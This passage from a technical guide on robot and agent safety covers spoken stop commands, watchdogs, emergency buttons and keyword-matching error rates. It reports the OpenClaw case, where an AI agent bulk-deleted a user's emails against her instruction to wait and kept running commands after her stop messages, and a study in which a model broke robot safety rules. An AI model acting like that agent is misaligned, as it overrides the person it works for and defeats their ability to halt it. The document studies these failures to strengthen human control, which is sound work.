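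These rules leave one decision to a trained human driver. A home robot has no driver, and the language model can't be consulted on the direct path. But much of what the driver needs to know, such as whether the train is at a platform or in a tunnel, can be measured, and a conventional program can act on measurements.

### A fixed response for each state

The procedure begins with a list of the machine's operating states. Two states should be listed separately if the same stop would be safe in one and harmful in the other. For a robot arm, the useful distinctions are whether it is moving, whether it is holding something and whether it is touching somebody. The list should also cover posture for a humanoid and height for a drone.

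The designer then chooses one response for each state by asking what would happen if the machine froze, if it lost power and if it carried on for another second. Each state needs a sensor that can detect it without the language model. When somebody says "stop", the controller reads the sensors, identifies the state and runs the response chosen for it.

The machine's response should not depend on which safety keyword someone shouts, because people in a panic don't choose their words carefully. Someone with a trapped hand may shout "stop" when they need the machine to let go. If different words triggered different responses, that person would also have to remember which one to shout.

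The following table works this through for an arm that helps somebody at home.

| State | How the controller recognises it | What the arm does | What the gripper does | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No joint is moving, no load, no contact | Stays still and refuses start commands | Stays as it is | Off, with brakes on |
| Moving empty | Joints are moving, no load, no contact | Brakes hard along its path | Stays as it is | Off once it stands still |
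| Holding a hot drink | The wrist sensor registers a weight | Brakes gently and keeps the cup upright | Keeps its grip | On for as long as the grip or the posture needs it |
| Touching a person | Joint or wrist sensors register unexpected force | Stops pushing and backs off a few centimetres | Opens if it is closed on somebody and carries no load | Off once the contact has ended |

If a person says "stop" while the arm is idle, the command should block any planned movement that hasn't started. The person may have said it because the arm was about to move, or because they were about to reach under it.

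When the arm is moving empty, it can brake hard because it has nothing to spill or drop. A category 1 stop is suitable here because it keeps the arm on its path, while a category 0 stop might let it swing into something nearby. If the arm moves at 250 millimetres per second and slows at 2.5 metres per second squared, it stops in a tenth of a second and travels 1.25 centimetres.

**Holding a hot drink.** The same braking could spill the drink and scald somebody. When a cup slows at a rate *a*, the drink's surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is *a*/*g*, where *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 metres per second squared. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises at the wall by 4 centimetres × *a*/*g*. At 2.5 metres per second squared that is about 1 centimetre, and sloshing can roughly double it, so a mug filled to within a centimetre or two of the rim may spill. At 0.5 metres per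 second squared the rise is only 2 millimetres.

The gentler stop takes half a second, and the arm travels 6.25 centimetres in that time, which matters if a person is in the way. The designer can avoid most of this conflict by slowing the arm whenever it carries something. At 100 millimetres per second, it can brake just as gently and stop within 1 centimetre.

A wrist sensor measures weight but not temperature, so it can't tell tea from a spanner. The camera or the language model might recognise the tea, but the stop would then depend on correct recognition. Treating every load as a full cup of hot tea is safer, though the arm will sometimes brake more gently than it had to.

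If the gripper can hold the cup without power and the brakes can hold the arm, the controller can cut the power once the arm is still. Otherwise the power has to stay on until somebody takes the cup. A stop that leaves the power on is a category 2 stop, so it could not serve as the machine's emergency stop.

Freezing is the wrong response if the arm is pressing on somebody. A category 0 stop locks the brakes and can leave the person's hand pinned under the arm. In a category 2 stop, the motors may keep pushing to hold their position. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to include other functions that reduce harm, such as reversing a movement, but does not specify how they should work.

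For this arm, the best response is probably to retrace the last few centimetres of its path. That space was clear a moment earlier, and no other direction is known to be clear. Unlike the keyword "back away", this retreat has a fixed direction and distance. It can still go wrong if the arm has caught a sleeve or a finger. If resistance rises, the arm should stop retreating and use its motors only to support its own weight, so that the person or a helper can push it away by hand.

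A fair objection is that this response relies on motors and sensors in an emergency. If a faulty sensor caused the contact, the retreat may be faulty too. The button can still cut the power in that case, but somebody must then be able to free the hand, for instance by releasing the brakes manually.

An arm can be in two of these states at once, such as when it presses a full cup against someone's chest. The table stays short if contact determines how the arm moves and the load determines what the gripper does. In this case, the arm backs off slowly, keeping the cup upright and the gripper closed.

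The controller also needs a response for when it can't determine the state. If the weight sensor fails, the controller should act as if the machine is holding something, because dropping a cup is worse than gripping nothing. If the force sensors fail, the controller can't detect whether the arm is touching anybody, and retreating might hit somebody behind it, so a controlled stop followed by removal of power is the better default. Similarly, the train stops if the driver does not respond to the passenger alarm.

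The state can also change during the stop. An arm that needs 6 centimetres to stop may touch somebody after 3, so the controller has to keep reading the sensors until the arm is still. Testers should say "stop" just before and just after each change of state, such as the gripper closing on the cup, because the controller is most likely to pick the wrong line of the table at those times.

### Holding the stop

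A *latched stop* holds until a person deliberately resets it. ISO 13850 requires emergency stops to latch, and latching also suits a spoken "stop", because the machine can't reliably detect when everybody is clear of it.

The usual emergency stop button latches mechanically, so it stays down until whoever resets the machine releases it. A spoken command has no mechanical latch, only one in software, which could be lost if the controller reboots or if somebody switches the arm off and on again because it seems stuck. The controller should therefore store the latch in memory that survives a loss of power, and start up in the stopped state if it can't read that memory.

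Even a reliable latch does not make it safe to work inside the machine. ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, and a spoken stop that leaves the motors powered offers even less protection. Anyone who needs to reach in to free a jammed part should first disconnect the arm from its power supply.

### Who may reset it, and after what checks

Few people should be able to reset the machine, although almost anyone may stop it. The person who resets it must be able to see the whole area that the machine can reach. For a robot arm, this suggests a reset button fixed beyond the arm's reach, at a spot with a clear view of the arm. A reset from a phone in another room doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a reset by the language model, which has at most the view from its cameras. If a stop halts three arms, each arm needs its own reset unless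 one person can see all three areas.

The hardest case is a user who lives alone and can't press a button. If only a caregiver could reset the arm, this user would be stuck, perhaps with the arm stopped across their lap. They could instead reset it with a head switch or whatever other device they normally use, if the reset takes two separate actions that they are unlikely to perform by accident. They will probably know whether the arm is touching them, but if they have lost sensation there, the contact sensors have to detect it.

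The instructions for a machine must tell people to inspect it before they reset an emergency stop, according to ISO. For an arm with a spoken stop, the whole sequence could run as follows:

1. Look at everything within the arm's reach and make sure that nobody is touching it or standing there.
2. Find out why somebody said "stop", if possible by asking them, and deal with the cause.
3. Secure anything the gripper is holding, and check for damage.
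4. Reset the stop. The arm stays still, and the controller deletes the interrupted plan along with any commands still waiting in the queue.
5. Give a new command, which goes through the model path and the usual approval.

The reset must not itself start the machine, as ISO 13850 explicitly requires. A reset means only that the emergency is over. The person who presses it may have overlooked somebody behind the arm, and requiring a separate start command gives the overlooked person time to speak up or step away. It also prevents one accidental press, or one faulty contact in the reset button, from setting the arm moving.

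The controller deletes the old plan because the plan's assumptions may no longer hold. After a category 0 stop, the arm may be off its path. Somebody may have pushed it aside to free a hand or taken away the cup it was carrying. If the arm resumed the old trajectory, it could first sweep back to the path through the space where people have just been helping. The "OKAY" that restarts the Bangkok arm combines the last two steps in one word, and a mistaken "resume" can also have serious consequences.

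Latching suits machines that are safe at rest. A burning train stopped in a tunnel is not safe, and the Swiss requirement lets its driver set off again straight after the stop, without an inspection. A drone hovering on a low battery also can't wait for somebody to walk over and press a button. For such machines, the designer should latch the dangerous movement but still let the machine reach a safe state. After a "stop", the drone could not fly on to its destination until somebody reset it, but it could still land.

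## Building a path that does not depend on the model

The response a designer has chosen for each state runs only if the stop command reaches the controller, so the command needs a path that works even when the network is down or the language model has hung. VoiceGuard, the wheelchair-mounted arm built by Xiao and Cossovich, is a working prototype of such a path.

### VoiceGuard from microphone to arm

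Two detectors run continuously on a laptop. One matches the wake phrase "Hey Rudi", and the other matches "stop" and "pause". No audio leaves the laptop before the wake phrase, so the cloud model doesn't receive the household's conversations before then. The stop detector doesn't need the wake phrase, because saying "Hey Rudi, stop" would take longer and the software could miss either phrase.

After the wake phrase, the laptop streams the user's speech to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google language model that accepts audio directly. This removes the transcription stage and the errors it makes on short commands. The model can only propose an action, which it does by choosing from a fixed list of functions and filling in the details to produce a packet with six fields. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", the model enters the cup as the target and the user's mouth as the destination, names the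 routine to run, lists the checks the request must pass, and adds a transcript. The model should respond to "Bring that" with a question, and it should produce no packet for a remark to a caregiver.

The program that checks each request, called the ToolDispatcher, then works through its five checks in order:

1. The function and its fields match the fixed list.
2. The target and destination are present and unambiguous.
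3. A trained routine exists for the task, and the arm has authorisation to run it.
4. The controller is ready, the target is in view and no interruption is active.
5. Step size, speed and reach stay within set limits.

If a detail is missing or ambiguous, the system asks the user about it. Any other failure ends the request before the arm moves.

An accepted packet becomes a fixed instruction for SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Xiao and Cossovich trained a separate version for each pair of target and destination, using 50 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm. SmolVLA outputs movements in short batches, which the controller turns into motor commands. "Stop" and "pause" go directly to the controller, so neither model and none of the five checks can delay them.

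The 20 successful stops had a median delay of 210 milliseconds. They took place while the arm was approaching its target, which is a more realistic test than stopping an idle arm. The prototype also handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly and completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Missed grasps caused most of the failed deliveries.

The testers were lab members at a fixed tray, and a study with wheelchair users is still under ethics review. Some conditions that weaken the arms also affect speech, so the detector may do worse with the people the robot arm is meant for. The detector's false-trigger rate is still unknown. Xiao and Cossovich report only the median delay, but a designer also needs the longest.

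### Trying a fixed grammar before the model

The humanoid robot ARMAR-7 in Karlsruhe checks each command against a grammar before using a language model. Birr, Bärmann and colleagues describe the dispatcher that does this in *Balancing Responsiveness, Reliability, and Flexibility in Natural-Language Robot Interaction*. The grammar is a set of fixed patterns, such as "bring me the" followed by an object and, optionally, a location. If a recognised sentence matches a pattern, the robot runs the corresponding skill. Otherwise the dispatcher sends the sentence to the language model. For example, "move one step forward" matches a pattern, but a follow-up such as "a little further" goes to the model. The model needs the earlier command to interpret "further", so the dispatcher keeps a record of the commands that the grammar has handled and adds it to the model's prompt.

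The Karlsruhe order protects familiar commands from the model's delay and unpredictability. Its main risk is that these commands include ones that start a movement. The language model can call a function when a sentence is clearly not meant for the robot, but a sentence that matches the grammar never reaches the model. If somebody said "move one step forward" to a colleague while the robot was accepting commands, the robot could step forward.

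VoiceGuard runs its five checks after the model, which protects against a model that misreads a request or proposes something the arm shouldn't do. This order delays every task, but it seems the better choice for an arm that works close to someone's face, since the user can usually wait for a cup but not for the arm to stop.

Birr and colleagues report no measurements and don't say how ARMAR-7 handles "stop". If it were another pattern in the grammar, the grammar could miss it in two cases. ARMAR-7 reacts to commands only in a state of active attention, which ends after a timeout or when the robot starts to speak. And when the language model generates a question for the user, the dispatcher sends the answer straight to the model so that the grammar can't misinterpret it. If the user answered "Which cup?" with "Stop!", the command would go to the model. A detector that runs alongside the dispatcher,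 as VoiceGuard's does, would avoid both problems.

Some robots have no separate path, so the language model has to call a stop function. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested this arrangement for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The main tests used only text, with scripted commands and invented sensor readings. The prompt's rules included calling the stop function whenever a person came within half a metre. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, but GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session of 100 commands.

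The researchers then shortened the conversation history sent with each command. All three models made fewer mistakes overall, but GPT-4o-mini's rule violations rose from an average of 3.8 per session to 7.2. Stronger models would probably do better than these small ones, but a change to the conversation history should not affect whether a robot stops. Bajrami and colleagues themselves consider conventional monitors the obvious way to enforce such limits, and want to use language models for judgements that a sensor can't make, such as whether the operator seems distracted.

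### How far the arm travels

Xiao and Cossovich started their clock at the end of the word, but the arm is already moving while somebody says it. Suppose that saying "stop" takes 0.4 seconds and that a remote language model would add 1.5 seconds. Both figures are assumptions. For an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second, the distances are:

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "stop" | 0.40 s | 10 cm |
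| From the end of the word to the last joint motion | 0.21 s | 5 cm |
| Total on the direct path | 0.61 s | 15 cm |
| Extra delay from a remote model | 1.50 s | 38 cm |
| Total on the model path | 2.11 s | 53 cm |

The distances are slight overestimates because the arm slows down before it comes to rest. On the direct path, the arm covers most of the distance while the person is saying the word, so a faster detector could save at most a few centimetres, whereas bypassing the remote model saves 38.

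The delay can be longer or shorter than the assumed 1.5 seconds. *VoicePilot*'s early users waited a few seconds for a response. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a voice system for patients, allows 150 to 300 milliseconds for detecting the end of speech and recognising the words, then aims for the language model to begin its output within about 500 milliseconds. A robot with the same delays would travel another 16 to 20 centimetres before the model began its answer, so the total distance would be at least twice that of the direct path.

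A designer can also calculate the maximum speed from the clearance. If the arm must stop within 10 centimetres of its position when the person begins to speak, it can move at 0.16 metres per second with the direct path (0.10 / 0.61) but only at about 0.05 with the remote model (0.10 / 2.11). The direct path therefore lets the arm do its ordinary work about three times as fast. The person also needs time to notice the danger. If that takes half a second, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels another 12.5 centimetres on either path.

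To shorten the 210-millisecond delay, a designer would need to know how much detection, messages and braking each contribute, which Xiao and Cossovich don't report. On another robot, *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured about 15 milliseconds between sending a movement command and the robot following it. If VoiceGuard's arm is similar, most of its delay comes from detection and braking.

### Faults that reconnect the two paths

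A direct path that looks independent in a diagram can still depend on the model path in practice. The following faults are easy to miss in a demonstration because the stop works under ordinary conditions.

| Fault | How it shows | How to provoke it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" waits in the same queue as tasks | An idle arm responds quickly and a busy one slowly | Queue several tasks and say "stop" during the first | Give the stop its own channel, which the controller reads first |
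| The detector is deaf while the robot speaks | Stops fail only during the robot's own sentences | Say "stop" at several points in an announcement | Cancel the robot's voice in the microphone signal, or keep the arm still while it talks |
| Both paths share a process or a network | Stops fail when other commands fail | Kill the model's process, unplug the network and overload the processor | Run the detector separately, on the machine itself |
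| The planner issues new motion after the stop | The arm halts and then moves again | Say "stop" throughout a movement and record the joints for several seconds afterwards | Make the controller refuse all motion until the reset |

A stop detector that doesn't work while the robot is speaking can cause long delays. Robots often announce what they are about to do, and an arm that moves at 0.25 metres per second during a three-second announcement travels 75 centimetres before it can respond to a stop command. VoiceGuard's stop detector is always on, but the system also asks its questions aloud, and Xiao and Cossovich don't report testing "stop" during a question.

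In the Bangkok arm, the same speech module forwards tasks to the planner and detects "STOP". Sangchai and colleagues report that it detected "STOP" and "OKAY" reliably in all trials, which used three speakers. But those trials can't show what happens when the module crashes or the transcription service is unavailable.

A cloud service can also reject a request when it receives too many. The software of Bajrami and colleagues then retries up to ten times, with growing waits capped at 60 seconds. Retrying is sensible for a command like "wave to the visitors", but it could delay a stop command until the robot had finished what it was doing.

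Letting the model call the stop function as well provides a useful backup, since it may recognize "hold it" or "get off me" when the detector doesn't. The backup is less useful if the two paths share parts. Suppose the direct path misses 1% of stops and the model path misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, both paths miss the same stop 0.05% of the time, or once in 2,000 stops. If both run on a laptop that is frozen 0.5% of the time, that rises to about 0.55%, or once in 180. The laptop then causes about nine in ten of these double failures, so improving the detector or the model would hardly help.

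**Motion after the stop.** Many robot models plan several steps ahead. On one benchmark, the model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) predicts 16 steps at a time and executes eight of them before predicting again. If an arm ran ten steps per second, those eight would take 0.8 seconds and move it 20 centimetres at the speed used above. If a stop only prevented further planning, the arm would still finish those eight steps, so the controller has to discard any that remain.

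New movements can also arrive after a stop. SmolVLA generates movements separately from executing them, according to *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026). It could therefore finish generating a batch just after the stop, based on a camera image taken before it. VoiceGuard's fourth check rejects new requests during an interruption, but it runs before a task begins and may not catch later batches from a task that has already passed the check.

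The controller can reject late batches by keeping a counter and accepting only batches that carry its current value. If the counter is at 7 when somebody says "stop", the controller raises it to 8 and rejects any batch still labelled 7, even one that arrives minutes later, after somebody has reset the arm. The planner receives the new number only with a new, approved command after the reset.

Late movement would have lengthened the measured delay in the VoiceGuard tests, because Xiao and Cossovich timed each stop until the last joint motion. But one late batch in 20 trials would barely change the median.

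### Watchdogs

If the laptop running the detector freezes, the controller receives no stop messages, just as it would if nobody had said "stop". A *watchdog* timer lets the controller tell the two cases apart. The detector sends regular messages that reset the timer. If those messages no longer arrive, the timer runs out and the controller stops the machine.

Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, turns off motor power if a program that must stay in contact with it fails to check in, according to the company's *Robot Services*. Under the company's *E-Stop Service*, each such program registers with the robot and must check in before a set timeout. The robot answers each check-in with a new number, and the next message must return that number with all its binary digits flipped. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer, so a program stuck repeating an old message can't keep the motors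 on. Because an abrupt loss of power makes Spot drop, the company encourages developers to use commands that bring it to a controlled stop first where possible.

Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* describes a more gradual response. In its example, Spot records the lost contact after 10 seconds, starts to return along its route after 15, shuts off motor power after 25 and turns itself off after 60. These delays could suit a robot inspecting an empty site, but an arm beside a person needs a far shorter time limit.

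The timeout determines how far a machine can move before the watchdog reacts. If the detector sends a message every 0.1 seconds and the timeout is 0.35 seconds, the watchdog tolerates two lost messages in a row. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels at most about 9 centimetres before it begins to brake. A shorter timeout would reduce this distance but cause more needless halts on an unreliable link. Designers should also check the timeout setting. On Spot, the timeout for one required type of program can be as long as 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours). Since version 3.3, the robot can also operate without the service.

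A detector can also answer every message correctly while its microphone is unplugged, so its check-ins should confirm that new audio is arriving. A program can test this by looking for the faint background noise that a working microphone picks up even in a quiet room. Xiao and Cossovich describe no watchdog between their laptop and the arm.

Losing the connection to a cloud model doesn't have to trigger the watchdog. VoiceGuard's arm could finish a delivery without Gemini, because SmolVLA runs on local hardware and the user could still say "stop". If a person is steering the robot remotely, however, they also rely on the remote link to stop it, so the robot should not keep moving when the link is lost.

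### The robot on the floor in Beijing

An incident at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 may have involved a lost link. A video shows a humanoid robot lying on the exhibition floor and thrashing its arms and legs while staff try to intervene. According to NDTV (2026), the robot's remote-control connection "reportedly failed" before it fell, and engineers appeared to struggle to power it down. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) also describes the lost connection as something reported, and both articles include posts on X that make the same claim. RIA Novosti (2026), which relies on a visitor's video and a report by the Chinese news portal Cnwest, describes the fall and the failed attempts to bring the robot under control but doesn't mention a lost connection.

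None of the three articles names the manufacturer or gives an official cause. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes several malfunctions around the conference to "technical failures". It is dated two days before the reports of this incident, so it may concern other robots.

The fall, the thrashing and the staff's efforts are therefore fairly well established, but the lost connection is not. It's also unclear whether the robot had a watchdog or an emergency stop button. If the connection did fail, a working watchdog should have triggered a stop. But a lost connection alone wouldn't explain the thrashing, since a robot without new commands could stand still or sit down. The motion software may also have failed, in which case a watchdog that only sent it a stop command might not have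 stopped the robot. A watchdog should therefore be able to cut motor power without going through the motion software, at least as a last resort and in a way that suits the machine's state.

### Why the emergency stop button has to stay

The direct path depends on both the detector and the controller. If the controller freezes or sends faulty commands to the motors, it may not act on a "stop" that the detector has recognised correctly. A hard-wired emergency stop removes power without relying on the controller. Xiao and Cossovich describe VoiceGuard as an additional software layer above protections such as collision detection and limits on speed and force, and they mention no emergency stop button on the prototype.

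The user could also be unable to say "stop" during an ordinary delivery by VoiceGuard's arm, for instance because the cup is pressed against their lips or they are choking on the drink. The spoken stop would then fail even though every part of the direct path was working.

The emergency stop button has to be physical, because a red button on a tablet sends a software message over a link that can fail. If a humanoid's only button is on its back, staff have to reach between its thrashing limbs to press it, so there should be another button out of the robot's reach. For VoiceGuard, a caregiver could have a button at the edge of the room, and the user could have a switch beside their head, wired into the arm's power supply. The arm may need brakes or a support so that it doesn't sink onto the user's lap when the power is cut.

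Testers can check whether the button works independently by switching off the laptop, freezing the controller's software mid-movement and pressing the button. If the arm keeps moving, the button depends on the software it was supposed to bypass.

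## Writing the matching rule and measuring its errors

A typed or spoken stop command takes effect only if it satisfies the *matching rule*, the test for whether an input counts as a safety keyword. If the rule is too narrow, a person can ask the machine to stop and get no response, however well the designer has separated the direct path from the model. If it is too broad, the machine halts when nobody wants it to.

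### Three ways to match text

*Whole-message matching* accepts a message only if the entire message is on a list. *Substring matching* accepts any message that contains the letters s-t-o-p in a row. *Approximate matching* accepts a message if any word in it is close to "stop", for instance with one letter added, missing or changed. All three work on typed commands and on transcripts of spoken ones.

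The table assumes that "stop" is the only entry on the list and that the program first converts capitals to lower case and removes trailing punctuation.

| Message | Whole-message | Substring | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| "STOP!!!" | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| "please stop" | Missed stop | Stops | Stops |
| "don't stop" | Continues | False trigger | False trigger |
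| "stop by the kitchen" | Continues | False trigger | False trigger |
| "arrête" (French for "stop") | Missed stop | Missed stop | Missed stop |
| "shop" | Continues | Continues | False trigger |
| "stp" (a typing error) | Missed stop | Missed stop | Stops |

Whole-message matching errs here only by missing stop commands, and it would also miss "STOP!!!" unless the program first lowercased the text and removed punctuation. Substring matching catches "please stop" but also reacts to "nonstop" and "stopwatch". Matching the whole word "stop" would exclude those two but still halt the machine on "stop by the kitchen".

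Approximate matching recognises "stop" despite typing errors and also catches the German "stopp". It can't catch the Russian "стоп", which sounds much like the English word but shares no character codes with it. Matching "shop" is a false trigger in typed text but may be useful in a transcript, where the speech recogniser could have mistranscribed a shouted "stop".

The comparison used to decide which commands may skip the model also works for individual phrases. For an arm next to a person, the illustrative figures used there gave a threshold of 0.7% for "stop", so a phrase belongs on that arm's list if more than about one in 134 uses of it is a real request to halt. "Please stop" easily qualifies. Even "don't stop" might qualify in a transcript, because the speech service supplies the punctuation and can turn "Don't! Stop!" into "Don't stop." A robot that runs errands around the house needs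 a tighter rule, because its users may say "stop by the kitchen" without wanting it to halt.

A loose rule is easier to justify when a false match does little harm. The voice assistant in *AnovaX* (2026) wakes when a phrase contains "anova" and a trigger word such as "hey" or "hi". "I said hi to Anova" contains both words and should wake the assistant, although *AnovaX* claims that ambient chatter cannot accidentally trigger an action. Waking by mistake does little harm here, because the model still has to interpret whatever comes next.

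### "STOP OPENCLAW"

In February 2026, a strict matching rule contributed to the loss of control over OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs commands on its user's computer and takes instructions through chat messages. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

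The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Yue says her instruction was lost in the process, but that may not be the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

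The agent began to clear the inbox in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed all its processes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that by then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. She later called her reliance on the test inbox a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

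PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue on X saying that the word "stop" alone would have aborted the task. The program's code supports this. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to that code, shows both the old rule and the new one. The old rule removed spaces from both ends of a message, converted it to lower case and checked whether the whole message was one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's three messages matches. "Stop" alone would have matched, although nobody has shown that the abort would then have worked in her session.

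Adding a name or an explanation is quite natural when an agent seems not to be responding, though PC Gamer found it strange that she never tried the word by itself and allowed that the episode might not have been real. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident entry with AI-generated text, describes a malfunction in which the agent ignored her commands. It leaves out the matching rule, the part a programmer could most easily fix. The rule had worked as designed, and the developers had even written a test requiring that "stop please" not count as a request to abort.

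The code change expanded the list from six phrases to twenty, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". It also made the program ignore extra spaces, punctuation at the end of a message, and the difference between straight and curly apostrophes. "Do not do that" still didn't match, and a new test checked for this.

The developers soon changed their minds and added "do not do that" as a stop phrase, along with stop words in languages such as Spanish, Hindi and Arabic (OpenClaw, 2026). The change appears in the release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1, whose number corresponds to the day after Yue's post. The notes don't mention Yue, but the list now contained all three of her messages, so her case very probably prompted the change.

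The new version still uses "strict standalone matching", in the words of the release notes. In a later OpenClaw test file, "please stop" and "do not do that" abort the task, but "please do not do that" doesn't. Judging by the published list, "STOP OPENCLAW NOW" wouldn't abort it either.

Strict matching is defensible for such an agent because "stop" often appears in ordinary requests, such as "stop the weekly newsletter" or "find the nearest bus stop". A false trigger would also lose work, because an abort clears the queued follow-up messages and ends the runs of any sub-agents, the helpers started for parts of the task. A pause would lose much less. Whenever a message of up to four words contained "stop", the agent could hold its next command and ask whether to abort. This rule would have caught two of Yue's three messages. It would also react to "don't stop", but that would delay the user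 by only a few seconds.

### Messages that match nothing

Even a long list of stop phrases won't contain "that's my sleeve" or "get it off me". The program should pass such messages on to the model, which may recognize them as requests to stop. That stop comes later than a direct one, but it is better than no response.

Some designs unintentionally remove this second chance. The Bangkok arm sends a sentence to its planner only if it ends with "execute", so "Careful, my hand's in there" would reach neither the planner nor the direct path. While *AnovaX* is asleep, it discards everything that doesn't wake it. VoiceGuard's cloud model receives no audio before "Hey Rudi", so "get it off me" wouldn't reach it.

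A designer could lift these restrictions while the machine is moving and let the model call only the stop function in response to such remarks. A misunderstanding would then cause a needless halt at worst. A household that doesn't want its conversations sent to a cloud service could run a smaller model on the machine itself.

Limiting the model in this way also protects against speech recognition errors, because a model that can only stop the arm can't turn a misheard remark into a new movement. *When Robots Mishear Us* simulated such errors and combined them with two existing sets of safety tests, SafeAgentBench and POEX. Some errors kept the structure of the sentence but made it ambiguous in a harmful way. The errors could lead the AI models that control robots to accept and execute harmful instructions. Because the researchers simulated the errors, their results don't show how often this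 happens in a kitchen.

The second chance can easily come too late. According to OpenClaw's help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message sent during a task by default reaches the model at the next "model boundary", presumably the next time the program calls the model. A message sent during a long command has to wait. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. The published accounts don't show whether the model received her messages during the task, but the agent issued further commands after she sent them.

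OpenClaw users can also choose a setting in which every new message aborts the current task. This setting needs no matching rule and would have caught "Do not do that", but a harmless "thanks, looks good" would abort the task too.

### Setting the threshold for speech

For speech, the designer also has to choose the score at which the keyword detector reports the word "stop". Lowering this threshold catches more mumbled or distant commands, but also more sounds that only resemble "stop", so the designer has to weigh missed stops against false triggers per hour.

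Suppose somebody uses an assistive arm for 14 hours a week and says "stop" once a week. The error rates below are invented. The penalties, 5 for a needless halt and 10,000 for a missed emergency, come from the earlier example. The last column assumes that only one real stop in a hundred is an emergency, which lowers the average penalty for a miss to about 105.

| Threshold | Missed stops | False triggers per hour | Weekly cost if every stop is an emergency | Weekly cost if one in a hundred is |
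|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.5 | 135 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1 | 307 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.01 | 1,001 | 11 |

If every stop is an emergency, the lowest threshold is clearly best, even though it causes seven needless halts a week. If emergencies are rare, the middle threshold is slightly better than the highest and much better than the lowest. The threshold can also change during operation. An arm could use 0.3 while it moves close to somebody and 0.8 while it is idle.

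Another way to reduce false triggers is to require the word to be repeated. One prompt Steinberg and Gal tested instructs the model to act on a spoken safety command only after at least three consistent signals within five seconds. This would filter out most stray words, but someone who says "stop" only once would get no response.

Repeating the command doesn't eliminate missed stops. If a detector catches 95% of single utterances and a person says "stop" three times, a rule that requires all three matches misses 14% of these requests (1 − 0.95³). A rule that requires only one match misses about one in 8,000 (0.05³). Both figures assume independent errors, but a noise that masks the first "stop" may also mask the second.

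The machine also keeps moving while the system waits for the word to be repeated. If the person says the word every 0.6 seconds, the third utterance comes 1.2 seconds after the first, and an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels another 30 centimetres in that time. The rule offers little protection against someone who deliberately repeats the word to halt the machine.

### Noise, shouting, accents and impaired speech

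A threshold that works in a quiet laboratory can fail in a workshop. Background noise and shouting make a real "stop" less like the examples the detector was trained on, so its score tends to fall. Lowering the threshold to compensate will cause more false triggers, some of which may come from the same noise.

Accents can change how "stop" sounds. A Spanish speaker may say something like "estop", and a German "Stopp" begins with a "sh" sound. A person with a speech impairment may say the word slowly, softly or without a clear "t", and their pronunciation may change during the day as they tire.

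An average miss rate can hide these differences. If a detector misses 0.5% of stops for 95 users out of 100 and 20% for the other five, the overall miss rate is about 1.5%. That looks tolerable, but for five people the stop command fails one time in five, and they may well be the people who can't reach a button. Testers should therefore report the miss rate separately for each group of speakers and each kind of noise.

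When an assistive arm has only one user, the designer can set the threshold from recordings of that person saying "stop" at different times of day. If the recordings score too low for any workable threshold, the designer can choose another word or sound that the person produces more consistently.

Published tests of complete robots provide little guidance on matching rules and their error rates. Xiao and Cossovich use openWakeWord, an open-source keyword detector, but don't report its threshold or any tests with noise, shouting or impaired speech. Sangchai and colleagues expect the transcription service to handle background noise and different speaking styles, but report no separate test of either. Error rates measured for another word or with another microphone wouldn't be enough, because both the word and the microphone affect the scores.

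### How many trials are enough

After *n* trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, and the exact limit is easy to calculate. If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

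*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a detector catches every stop command in 20 trials, its miss rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. A detector with that miss rate, about one stop in seven, would pass such a test once in every 20 attempts. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

Measuring false triggers requires counting hours of listening instead of trials. If false triggers occur at random at an average rate of one per 168 hours (a week), the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/168). This falls to 5% when *T* is about 503 hours, or three weeks of continuous listening.

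A tester who allows for a few errors needs a longer test:

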